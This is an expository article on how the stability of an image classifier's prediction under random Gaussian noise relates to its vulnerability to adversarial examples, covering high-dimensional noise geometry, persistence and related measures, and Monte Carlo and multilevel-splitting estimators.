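# Prediction stability under Gaussian noise as a measure of a classifier's adversarial vulnerability

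## Why can a classifier withstand random noise and still fail under a tiny chosen change?

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". It receives the picture as a list of numbers, and the length of that list is the input dimension (n). For example, CIFAR-10 is a research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, by convention between 0 and 1. A picture is a point in a space with n axes, and changing the picture moves the point. The trained model, or base classifier (f), assigns a class to every point in this space, even though the vast majority of points look like static to a person. Most classifiers compute a score for each class and return the class with the highest score.

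Each class occupies a region of the input space, possibly in several pieces, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. The boundary between two classes is flat if the classifier is linear, meaning that its scores are weighted sums of the input values, but a neural network's boundary can bend. The margin (r) of an input is its Euclidean distance to the nearest input that receives a different class. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all n input values. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the same quantity as the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. A misclassified picture also has a margin, so a large margin is not evidence that the predicted class is correct.

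### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gives it the wrong class. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change that makes a network return a chosen wrong class while keeping every pixel value in its valid range. The exact solution is hard to compute for a neural network, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to find an approximate one. For every network and every sample they studied, they found an altered version that was hard to tell from the original by eye and that the network misclassified. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with a different design, or networks trained on entirely different pictures, so the errors are hard to attribute to an accident of one training run.

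Researchers define a "wrong" prediction in different ways. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three definitions: the new prediction differs from the old prediction, from the true class of the altered picture, or from the true class of the original. These are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows.

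Szegedy and colleagues also compared their chosen changes with random ones, using MNIST pictures of handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each. For two small neural networks, chosen changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training pictures to zero. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, a larger disturbance, caused no errors in either network, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on at most 5 percent of pictures. In a further test with noise of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every picture. Later work found a simpler explanation that needs only a few facts about noise in high dimensions.

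### How long is Gaussian noise?

Isotropic Gaussian noise adds an independent random draw to each of the input's n numbers. The draws come from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. "Isotropic" means that the noise spreads equally in all directions. The square of each draw averages σ², so the sum of the n squares averages nσ². The length of the noise vector is the square root of that sum, so it should be close to σ√n.

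The length of a Gaussian noise vector in n dimensions is usually very close to σ√n. Vershynin proves in *High-Dimensional Probability* that for σ = 1 the length stays within a roughly constant distance of √n however large n becomes, so the draws lie in a thin spherical shell. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so for σ = 0.1 the length is about 5.54, with a standard deviation of only about 0.07. Practically every noisy copy of the picture lies between 5.3 and 5.8 away from it. Almost no draws land near the original picture, even though the density of the noise is highest there, because that region has so little volume compared with the space further out.

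### Where the length goes

Whether a noisy copy crosses a decision boundary depends on how far it moves towards that boundary rather than how far it moves overall. Vershynin shows that rotation leaves the standard normal distribution unchanged, so the noise along any fixed direction is a one-dimensional normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension n.

Noise of total length 5.54 typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture by only about 0.1, forwards or backwards, along the direction that leads straight to the nearest point of the boundary. That direction accounts for an average of 0.01 of the noise's squared length of 30.72, or one part in 3,072. If the boundary is flat, the rest of the movement runs parallel to it and cannot carry the picture across, however long it is. An attacker puts the whole change into the direction that leads straight to the boundary.

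Working out the chance of a crossing takes one more tool. The function Φ, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, gives the probability that a standard normal draw falls below a given value. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, goes the other way, from a probability to the value:

| Probability | Φ⁻¹ of that probability |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 |

A normal variable is less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 99 percent of the time, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. Φ⁻¹ is zero at a probability of one half and negative below that.

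*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives a worked example. Suppose a linear classifier gets 1 percent of noisy copies of an input wrong at σ = 0.1. By an exact formula for flat boundaries, the boundary must then lie 2.33σ, or about 0.23, from the original input. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would lie about 0.17 from the original, closer than the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the nearest error is still 0.23 away, but a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far, and 99 percent of the copies are still classified correctly. The extra distance comes from noise in directions parallel to the boundary, which doesn't make the copies any more likely to cross it.

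*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers a linear score, in which each pixel value has a weight, and allows every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε. The attacker raises pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so every change pushes the score the same way. With n weights of average size m, the score moves by εmn. If the sign of each change is random instead, the changes mostly cancel. Their average effect is zero, and for weights of similar size the typical effect is only about εm√n. With 3,072 inputs, the chosen perturbation is therefore about 55 times as strong as a random one of the same length. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the attack on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error, and with ε = 0.25 the error rose to 99 percent. They concluded that a model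 can have adversarial examples without being highly nonlinear, since many small aligned changes are enough.

### Do real networks behave this way?

The argument so far assumes a flat boundary, but the boundaries of neural networks are curved. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) showed that linear classifiers are more robust to random noise than to adversarial changes by a factor proportional to √n. Fawzi and colleagues extended this result to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. They found that the distance one must move from an input along a random line to change its class is on the order of √n times the margin, or roughly 55 margins for CIFAR-10. Their estimates matched measurements on several deep networks, which suggests that the boundaries of those networks are fairly flat near natural images.

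They also studied attackers who can search for the best change only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The factor then falls to √(n/m). An attacker confined to a random 1 percent of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times the margin, which may still be too small to see.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested this phenomenon directly on image data in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, where they call it the "paradox of apparent stability". They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplane against cat, and trained a separate network on each. In the median problem, a simple gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90 percent of test pictures. For each of these vulnerable pictures, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to a set multiple of the successful attack's length, and checked whether any of them changed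 the predicted class. At least one did for 0.17 percent of the pictures when the limit was twice the attack's length, 2.57 percent at five times and about 41 percent at ten times. Testing these networks with random noise of about the attack's size would therefore have revealed almost none of their vulnerability.

The success rate of random noise at ten times the attack's length is higher than a flat boundary allows. Sutton and colleagues prove that a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability at most ½(1 − r²/δ²)^(n/2). With n = 3,072 and δ ten times r, that is about one in ten million, so 2,000 draws should almost never succeed, but they succeeded for two pictures in five. Either the boundaries are curved or the attack did not find the shortest perturbation that crosses them. The second is quite likely at least part of the explanation,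 since the attack searched along a single direction for each picture, and the length of a successful attack is only an upper limit on the margin. The broad finding still holds, but the multiples are relative to the length of the attack that was found, which may overstate the networks' true margins.

Researchers don't yet know whether the margin is small because of high-dimensional geometry together with the data, or because of the design of the networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same images to a range of resolutions and found that adversarial examples became steadily easier to construct as the input dimension grew. Several theorems predict such an effect, but they assume that each class spreads fairly smoothly through the space, and the real image classes in this study were much more tightly confined.

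### Easy to sample, hard to compute

Two remedies are common. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains it to classify them correctly. Gaussian data augmentation adds Gaussian noise to the training inputs without changing their labels.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes the problem of adversarial examples as unsolved after more than a decade of work. It reports that an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78 percent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but none of them once an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8/255, about 3 percent of its range. Such a shift has a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, less than a third of the length of Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench,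 a public leaderboard, classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.28 percent under attacks with the same limit.

Even these scores are upper limits, because when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A successful attack shows only that the margin is no larger than the change it made. Salvatore and colleagues make this point about robust accuracy in general. Ford and colleagues considered it infeasible to compute the exact distance to the nearest error, so they reported the nearest error that a gradient-based search could find.

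The stability of a prediction under random noise is easy to measure by drawing noisy copies of the input, running the classifier on each and counting how many keep the original class. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes describing an input's surroundings this way instead of measuring its distance to the boundary. Other researchers go further and build a new classifier from a vote over the noisy copies. Bell and colleagues consider it an advantage that their measure is insensitive to rare counterexamples. If a thin spike of another class reached close to the input, the distance to the boundary would shrink to almost nothing, but hardly any random draws would land in the spike. This insensitivity may well be a merit when describing the general shape of a region, but it is a worry for a defender, since an attacker looks for exactly such spikes. Can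 the response to random noise stand in for the worst case, which is hard to compute?

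## What does it mean for a prediction to be stable under Gaussian noise?

Comparing random noise with the worst case requires an exact measure of how a classifier responds to noise at a given input. Let x be the input and f(x) the class that the base classifier assigns to it. Adding isotropic Gaussian noise of scale σ turns x into a noisy copy x′. The stability probability, p(σ), is the probability that the copy keeps the class, so that f(x′) = f(x). Bell and colleagues write it as an integral over the whole input space:

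p(σ) = 1/(σ√(2π))ⁿ · ∫ 1[f(x′) = f(x)] · exp(−‖x′ − x‖² / 2σ²) dx′

The term 1[f(x′) = f(x)] is 1 wherever the classifier returns the same class as at x, and 0 elsewhere. The rest of the expression is the probability density of the noise, which depends only on σ, n and the distance ‖x′ − x‖ between the copy and the original. The integral is therefore the probability that a noisy copy falls in the region of x's class. That region includes any separate pieces, even if another class lies between them and x. Nobody can solve this integral exactly for a typical neural network, so researchers estimate it by sampling.

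### Stability and persistence

Bell and colleagues base two definitions on this probability. Both use a threshold γ, which lies strictly between 0 and 1:

- An input is (γ, σ)-stable if its stability probability at noise scale σ is at least γ.
- The γ-persistence of an input, written σ*, is the largest value such that the input is (γ, σ)-stable at every noise scale σ below it.

A stability test uses a fixed noise scale and threshold and gives a yes-or-no result. To find the persistence, one keeps the threshold fixed and increases the noise from zero until the stability probability first drops below it. The persistence is the noise scale at that point, in the same units as the input values. In their conclusion, Bell and colleagues call persistence the smallest noise scale at which the prediction is stable, which must be a slip, since the prediction is also stable at every scale below the persistence.

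Any input that is not on the decision boundary has a persistence above zero, because some small ball around it lies entirely within its class, and nearly all noisy copies land inside that ball if σ is small enough. The stability probability changes continuously as σ grows, so it equals γ at some finite σ*.

Neither definition rules out adversarial examples: a (0.7, σ)-stable input may lose its class in up to 30 percent of noisy copies.

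### A worked example

Suppose someone has measured the stability probability of a CIFAR-10 picture at five noise scales, with these invented results:

| Noise scale σ | Stability probability | (0.7, σ)-stable? | (0.9, σ)-stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | yes | yes |
| 0.10 | 0.93 | yes | yes |
| 0.15 | 0.78 | yes | no |
| 0.20 | 0.64 | no | no |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | yes | no |

For each γ, the persistence lies between the smallest noise scale marked "no" in its column and the next smaller measured scale. For γ = 0.9 the first "no" is at σ = 0.15, so the persistence lies between 0.10 and 0.15, and linear interpolation puts it at about 0.11. For γ = 0.7 the first "no" is at σ = 0.20, and interpolation gives about 0.18. The picture is (0.7, σ)-stable again at σ = 0.25, but this does not affect its persistence. Both estimates assume that the stability probability does not dip below the threshold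 between the smaller measured scales, and five measurements cannot confirm this.

### Why every smaller noise scale matters

The stability probability can rise as noise increases, as it does from 0.64 to 0.72 in the table. Increasing σ moves the thin shell of noise outwards, and the probability depends on which classes the shell passes through.

As an extreme case in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, suppose a classifier returns "cat" within a distance of 2 from the input, "dog" between 2 and 8, and "cat" again beyond 8. At σ = 0.02, the noise has a length of about 1.1, and the classifier labels practically every noisy copy "cat". At σ = 0.1, the length is about 5.5, and the label is "dog" for practically every copy. At σ = 0.2, the length is about 11, and the label is "cat" again. The persistence is about 0.036, the scale at which the noise length reaches 2 and the copies enter the "dog"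 region. Without the clause about smaller scales, there would be no largest stable noise scale, and the input would seem immune to noise.

The clause makes no difference if the straight line from x to every other point in its predicted class stays within that class. In that case, any noise that leaves the prediction unchanged also leaves it unchanged when scaled down, so the stability probability never rises as σ grows. The class regions of a linear classifier all have this property, but those of a neural network may not.

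Bell and colleagues observed a similar rise and fall in a real network. They altered a photograph of a goldfinch from the ImageNet dataset so that the network classified it as an indigo bunting, another bird, and then added increasing amounts of noise. The share of noisy copies classified as "indigo bunting" fell quickly, "goldfinch" returned for a short range of noise scales, and then other classes replaced it. This example shows that a class's share among noisy copies can rise as well as fall, although it involves only one picture and the class that returned was "goldfinch", not the "indigo bunting" predicted for the altered picture.

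An earlier definition, from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, lacks the clause. That definition takes the largest radius at which a random point on a sphere around the input is classified differently from the input with probability at most ε. The omission is harmless for linear classifiers, which are the subject of that paper's results on random noise, but in the cat-and-dog example there would again be no largest radius.

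### When persistence is infinite

For some inputs, the stability probability never falls below γ, however strong the noise. The simplest case is a classifier that returns the same class for every input. Another is a classifier with two classes separated by one flat boundary. As σ grows, the distance from x to the boundary becomes negligible compared with the noise, and the stability probability falls towards one half without reaching it. With γ = 0.5 or less, every input off the boundary would therefore have infinite persistence.

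Persistence can be infinite even at higher thresholds if a class fills enough of the space. Suppose two flat boundaries cross at right angles, and x's class covers three of the resulting quarters while another class covers the fourth. If x lies in the quarter diagonally opposite the other class, its stability probability is above 0.75 at every noise scale and falls towards 0.75 as σ grows. The 0.7-persistence of x is then infinite, while its 0.9-persistence is finite. Bell and colleagues found that a "background class" often takes over when they add noise to adversarial examples. An input that already belongs to such a class could have a very large or infinite persistence, even if it looks nothing like a typical member of the class.

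For one very simple network trained on handwritten digits, Bell and colleagues measured an average 0.7-persistence of 12.22 for adversarial examples. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for these digits, noise at that scale has a standard deviation 12 times the whole range from black to white, and the digit would be invisible. A value that large reflects how the network classifies static and has little to do with how it recognizes digits. If the persistence is infinite, their search would never stop, because it keeps doubling the noise until the input becomes unstable.

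### Related measures

Persistence is close to a definition published six years earlier in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018). The paper multiplies random noise by a factor α and looks for the smallest α at which the class changes with probability at least ε, setting the value to infinity if there is none. Taking the smallest α has the same effect as persistence's clause about every smaller scale, since both pick out the first scale at which the probability crosses the threshold.

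The standard Gaussian noise in the 2018 version has a standard deviation of 1/√n in each coordinate, so its typical length is 1. Multiplying it by α gives noise of scale σ = α/√n and length about α. With ε = 1 − γ, the 2018 measure is therefore √n times the γ-persistence. This relation could fail only if the stability probability touched γ and rose again without going below it. In the worked example, the 0.7-persistence of 0.18 corresponds to α of about 10 for ε = 0.3. The 2018 version has the advantage that α is a distance in the input space, so one can compare it directly with the margin.

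In *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024) fix the noise scale and use the stability probability itself as their measure, which they call average-case robustness. To argue for it, they compare two inputs, A and B, that both have adversarial examples nearby. The classifier is right in 99 percent of the region around A but in only 1 percent of the region around B. A test that only checks whether an adversarial example exists gives the same result for both, even though a random point in the region around B is almost always one.

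Han and colleagues add that an adversarial example must exist whenever average-case robustness is below 1. This is informative only if the noise stays within a small ball around the input. Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so if another class occupies any volume anywhere in the space, average-case robustness is below 1 at every input.

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019), in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*, replace the stability probability with a stricter score. An input scores 1 if all m of its noisy copies keep its class and 0 otherwise. An input with stability probability p therefore scores 1 with probability p^m. With p = 0.99, that probability is 82 percent for 20 copies, 37 percent for 100 and about 0.004 percent for 1,000, so the score means little unless m is known. Their experiments used a single noise vector of length σ√n at each noise scale. With one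 copy the test is no longer strict, and its average over many pictures is close to the average stability probability.

All these measures belong to a family called probabilistic robustness. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines it as the probability that a random perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged, where the perturbation is drawn from a chosen distribution within a ball around the input. Gaussian noise does not strictly fit this definition because it has no maximum length, but in high dimensions almost all of it falls within a ball of radius slightly larger than σ√n. Zhao also points out that a method can use random noise without belonging to the family. For example, randomised smoothing builds a new classifier from a vote over noisy copies of the input, and uses the noise to prove that no perturbation within a certain distance changes the result.

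The term "probabilistic robustness" can be misleading. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) notes that it may also refer to the probability that a randomly drawn input has a proof covering every perturbation within a set distance. A figure of 90 percent could therefore mean that 90 percent of perturbations leave the prediction unchanged, or that 90 percent of inputs have a proof that no perturbation within that distance changes it.

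| Measure | What one fixes | What one reads off |
|---|---|---|
| Stability probability, or average-case robustness (Han and colleagues) | σ | The share of noisy copies that keep the class |
| (γ, σ)-stability (Bell and colleagues) | σ and γ | Whether that share is at least γ |
| γ-persistence (Bell and colleagues) | γ | The noise scale at which the share first drops below γ |
| Smallest noise scaling (Franceschi and colleagues) | ε | The approximate noise length at which a share ε of copies first changes class |
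| All-samples score (Alfadly and colleagues) | σ and m | 1 if all m copies keep the class, otherwise 0 |
| Probabilistic robustness (Zhao) | A distribution within a ball | The share of perturbations that leave the class unchanged |

### Predicted class or true label?

The definitions so far compare the classifier's prediction for the noisy copy with its prediction for the original input, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Other researchers compare the noisy copy's prediction with the true label. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, describes its measure as the probability that the prediction remains unchanged, but its formula uses the true label.

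The two versions are identical for a correctly classified input but can differ greatly for a misclassified one. If a classifier labels a cat as a dog and does the same for 95 percent of noisy copies, the stability probability is 0.95, but the probability of a correct answer is at most 0.05.

Using the predicted class lets one apply the measure to an adversarial example and see how stable its wrong prediction is. But a network that assigns the same class to every input would get a perfect score, as Alfadly and colleagues note, so they compare only networks with similar accuracy on noise-free pictures. If the measure used true labels, a network that always predicts one class would score 10 percent on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, which are divided equally among ten classes.

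### Which threshold?

Bell and colleagues mostly use γ = 0.7 and call the choice arbitrary. They wanted a threshold high enough that some noise scale would clearly push the stability probability below it, but low enough to measure with a reasonable number of samples, since the number required grows rapidly as γ approaches 1.

The choice of γ can change the result considerably. For a flat boundary, the persistence is proportional to 1/Φ⁻¹(γ), so the 0.7-persistence is about 2.4 times the 0.9-persistence of the same input. This factor is the same for every input with a flat boundary, but when boundaries are curved, changing γ can also change the order of inputs. Suppose 15 percent of one input's noisy copies change class at a low noise scale, and hardly any more do until the noise is much stronger. Suppose none of another input's copies change class until a moderate noise scale, where 40 percent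 change at once. The first input could then have the higher 0.7-persistence and the second the higher 0.9-persistence.

Bell and colleagues tried several values of the threshold γ along two straight lines, each from a photograph to an adversarial version of it. Changing γ had little effect on persistence along one line and a larger effect along the other. They concluded that γ should not be too small. Two lines are not much evidence, so reporting persistence at more than one threshold would be safer.

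### Which noise?

An alternative to Gaussian noise is to draw points uniformly from a ball of radius R around the input. Bell and colleagues expect this to make little difference, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In 3,072 dimensions, practically every draw is in the outermost 1 percent of the radius. The ball therefore gives almost the same results as Gaussian noise with σ = R/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. They prefer Gaussian noise because its coordinates are independent, which makes it easier to draw and simplifies some calculations.

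Han and colleagues extend this to many other kinds of noise with independent coordinates. The movement towards a flat boundary is a weighted sum of many small independent draws, so it is approximately normal by the central limit theorem. The argument fails if the classifier relies on only a few pixels, because the sum then has too few terms.

Noise that is correlated between pixels can behave differently, since much more of its length may lie toward the boundary. Bell and colleagues suggest fitting the noise to the shape of the region around the input, with a separate scale for each main direction, but did not try it.

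Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that people who test a classifier rarely know what noise it will meet, and that Gaussian and uniform noise are only illustrations. They propose measuring the lowest probability of a correct answer over a set of distributions. This is at most the probability for any one distribution in the set, and at least the worst-case score, which is 0 if any allowed perturbation causes an error and 1 otherwise. If the set includes every distribution over the allowed perturbations, one of them puts all its probability on a single adversarial example, if one exists, so the measure equals the worst-case score. How much a tester can infer about an attacker from a result for random noise therefore depends on which distributions the tester allows.

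### Units and clipping

A noise scale has no meaning without the units of the input. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 becomes σ = 25.5. Many networks also rescale their inputs by dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.25, noise with σ = 0.1 added after this step is equivalent to noise with σ = 0.025 added before it. Bell and colleagues do not state the pixel range for their persistence values, so those values are hard to compare with results from elsewhere.

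Even in the same units, a given σ produces a longer noise vector when the input has more dimensions. At σ = 0.1, the vector's typical length is 2.8 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels but about 44 for an ImageNet picture with 196,608 values.

In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) multiply σ by the standard deviation of each input feature. This is useful for medical records, where columns have different units. It also changes which perturbations count as typical. For example, a pixel that is black in every picture has a standard deviation of zero, so it receives no noise.

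Gaussian noise also pushes some values outside the valid range. A black pixel has the value 0, so half of all draws make it negative. One can pass these values to the classifier, as Bell and colleagues do, or clip them to the nearest valid value. Clipping turns negative values into 0 but leaves positive ones unchanged, so black areas become brighter on average, by about 0.4σ per pixel. For a completely black picture of 784 pixels and σ = 0.1, this moves the picture by about 1.1 in the direction that brightens all pixels equally. Without clipping, the noise typically moves it by only 0.1 along that direction, and is as likely to darken it as to brighten it. A network that is sensitive to brightness could therefore be much less stable under clipped noise, even though clipping makes each perturbation smaller.

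As σ grows, clipping sends each value to 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, whatever the original picture was. The stability probability then approaches the share of these random patterns that the classifier assigns to the original picture's class. If it assigns most of them to "frog", a picture classified as a frog may have infinite persistence.

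## How is stability measured, and how many samples does it take?

The simplest estimate of the stability probability is the share of N noisy copies that keep the original class. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, meaning one based on random draws, and it approaches the stability probability as N grows.

The number of noisy copies that keep the class, out of N, behaves like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. If the true stability probability is p, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.7, this is about 0.046 with 100 copies and 0.014 with 1,000. About 95 percent of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so an estimate of 0.70 from 100 copies is compatible with a true probability from about 0.61 to 0.79. Halving the error takes four times as many copies. The formula does not depend on the input dimension,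 so for a given p, 1,000 copies give the same precision for an ImageNet photograph as for a handwritten digit, although each run of the classifier takes more compute for the photograph.

Bell and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of a handwritten digit at each of 100 noise scales, or 100,000 runs of the network for one picture. For ImageNet photographs they drew only 100 copies per noise scale. Han and colleagues report that the estimates for their image networks settled at around 10,000 copies, where the standard error is at most 0.005. The number of copies needed depends on the desired precision and has little to do with neural networks.

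### Searching for the persistence

Measuring persistence requires searching over noise scales. Bell and colleagues do this by bisection, in a procedure they call the Bracketing Algorithm. The user chooses the threshold γ, the number of noisy copies per measurement, a tolerance and a maximum number of steps.

1. Start with a lower noise scale of 0.5 and an upper one of 1.5, and estimate the stability probability at both.
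2. Halve the lower scale until its estimate is at least γ, and double the upper scale until its estimate is at most γ.
3. Estimate the stability probability at the midpoint of the two scales.
4. If this estimate is within the tolerance of γ, return the midpoint.
5. Otherwise, move the lower scale up to the midpoint if the estimate is above γ, or the upper scale down to it if the estimate is below γ.
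6. Repeat from step 3, and return the last midpoint if the steps run out.

The average 0.7-persistence of natural photographs on the ImageNet network VGG-16 was about 0.015. To reach a value that small, the search halves the lower scale six times, then bisects about eleven times to narrow the range to less than 0.001. With 1,000 copies per measurement, this takes roughly 20,000 runs of the network per photograph. Starting from scales closer to the answer would avoid many of these runs.

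Sampling error in the stability probability turns into error in the persistence, and the size of the effect depends on how steeply the probability falls near γ. For a flat boundary at distance r, the stability probability is Φ(r/σ). From the slope of this function one can work out how many copies, at a noise scale close to the persistence, give a standard error of 5 percent in the persistence:

| Threshold γ | Copies needed |
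|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2,500 |
| 0.9 | 710 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 |
| 0.999 | 3,700 |
| 0.9999 | 18,000 |

The number of samples needed rises as γ approaches 1, as Bell and colleagues warn, but on a flat boundary their usual threshold of 0.7 requires more samples than 0.9 or 0.99.

A threshold γ very close to 1 can also cause errors in the search. With γ = 0.999 and 1,000 copies, an average of one copy changes class when the noise scale equals the persistence, and 37 percent of the time none does. The estimate is then 1, and the search wrongly moves to a higher noise scale. The tolerance also has to be smaller than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.995 and a tolerance of 0.01, an estimate of 1 counts as a match, so the search can stop at a noise scale far below the persistence.

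Bisection also assumes that the stability probability crosses γ only once. If it falls, recovers and falls again, the algorithm may find a later crossing instead of the first, which defines persistence. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the persistence is about 0.036, but both starting scales, 0.5 and 1.5, put almost every copy in the outer "cat" region, so the algorithm doubles the upper scale forever. If a third class took over beyond a distance of 60, the algorithm would return about 1.08, thirty times the true persistence. Scanning upwards from a very small noise scale avoids this if the steps are smaller than the width of any dip in stability, but it takes many more runs.

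### Errors too rare to sample

Plain sampling works well when the class changes in 30 percent of noisy copies, but someone assessing a safety-critical system may care about a change in one copy out of a million. If the true error probability is q, the chance that N copies are all error-free is (1 − q)^N. For q equal to one in a million, this chance falls to 5 percent at about three million copies, so ruling out a higher error probability at 95 percent confidence takes about three million error-free copies. In general, N error-free copies rule out error probabilities above about 3/N at this confidence level. After 10,000 error-free copies, the error probability could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

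A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true error probability is one in two million, it will misclassify at least one of three million copies 78 percent of the time. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10 percent takes about 100 million copies.

*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses similar arithmetic to estimate the range of values inside a network from random samples. The number of samples determines the fraction of perturbations for which the range holds, at a chosen confidence. An attacker can still search the remaining perturbations.

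### Multilevel splitting

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid the need for millions of copies by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. Their method, adaptive multilevel splitting, comes from the statistics of rare events. It needs a measure of how close each copy is to changing class, so they subtract the original class's score from the highest score among the other classes. The difference is negative while the class stays the same and reaches zero when it changes.

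1. Draw N noisy copies and compute the score difference for each.
2. Set a level that the top 10 percent of the copies reach, or set it to zero if the top 10 percent have all changed class already.
3. Record the share of copies at or above the level, and discard the others.
4. Refill the set to N by duplicating survivors at random.
5. Move each copy through many small random steps. Reject any step that takes it below the level, and accept the others at a rate that keeps the copies distributed like the original noise. This turns the duplicates into fresh samples of noise that reaches the level.
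6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, and multiply the recorded shares together.

An error probability of 3 in 10 million, for example, is the product of six shares of 0.1 and a final share of 0.3, each large enough to estimate from a moderate number of copies.

If no perturbation changes the class, the level rises without ever reaching zero, so Webb and colleagues stop once the running product falls below a chosen minimum and return an estimate of zero. A positive estimate comes with actual perturbations that prove the class can change, while an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that such perturbations are rarer than the minimum.

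Splitting was tested on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already determined whether any allowed input violates each of 500 properties of this network, and splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws found no violation for 8 of the 172 properties that do have one. It took about three minutes per property, while splitting typically took three seconds. On image networks, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever errors were common enough for plain sampling to find. These tests used uniform noise, but splitting also works with Gaussian noise.

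Step 5 is the weak point, because the estimate is correct on average only if the small steps produce independent samples. CIFAR-10 pictures needed more steps than handwritten digits, which have about a quarter of the dimensions. Webb and colleagues also caution against relying on the method when there is an effective adversary, because adversarial examples may occupy a region whose probability is below the minimum or exactly zero.

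### Later estimators and their guarantees

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a pass-or-fail test with a stated error rate. The user picks a critical probability, and an input should pass only if its error probability is lower. The algorithm keeps as few as two noisy copies of the input. In each round it removes the copy with the lower score difference and replaces it with a randomly moved version of the other. The input fails as soon as both copies have changed class, and passes if this hasn't happened after a set number of rounds.

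With two copies, each round reduces the logarithm of the remaining probability by an average of one half. Reaching one in ten billion takes about 46 rounds on average, and requiring 64 rounds keeps the chance of a wrong pass at or below 1 percent. At 40 small moves per round, 64 rounds take about 2,560 runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion clean copies for the same confidence. The test needs fewer runs because their number grows with the logarithm of the inverse probability rather than with the inverse itself. On ImageNet photographs with a critical probability of 10⁻¹⁵, the test averaged about 1,000 to 1,500 runs per picture.

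The 1 percent guarantee is exact only if each replacement is independent of the other copy, which would take infinitely many random moves. Tit and colleagues also compared the test with an exact verifier on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Of the 112 cases in which the verifier found the safety property violated, the test passed 9, even with a critical probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. Tit and colleagues got the same decisions when they repeated the runs, and concluded that the violations were rarer than the critical probability. If so, the test worked as designed, but an attacker could still use the inputs that violate the property in those nine cases.

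For handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the test passed 85 percent of pictures, while a fast conventional verifier, which considers the worst case, proved only 22 percent safe. That verifier rejects many safe pictures, so the share with no adversarial example in this range should lie between the two figures.

Black-box methods like these move the copies without knowing which directions lead to errors. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) steers the moves towards errors using the network's gradient, which gives the direction in which the score difference rises fastest. On one handwritten digit, the earlier splitting method needed at least 500 moves per round to reach the average estimate that the new method reached with 10. With fewer moves, the splitting method underestimated the error probability, which makes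 a network look more robust than it is. For a ResNet-18 network on an ImageNet photograph, the splitting method returned zero even with large settings, while the gradient-based method found a positive probability.

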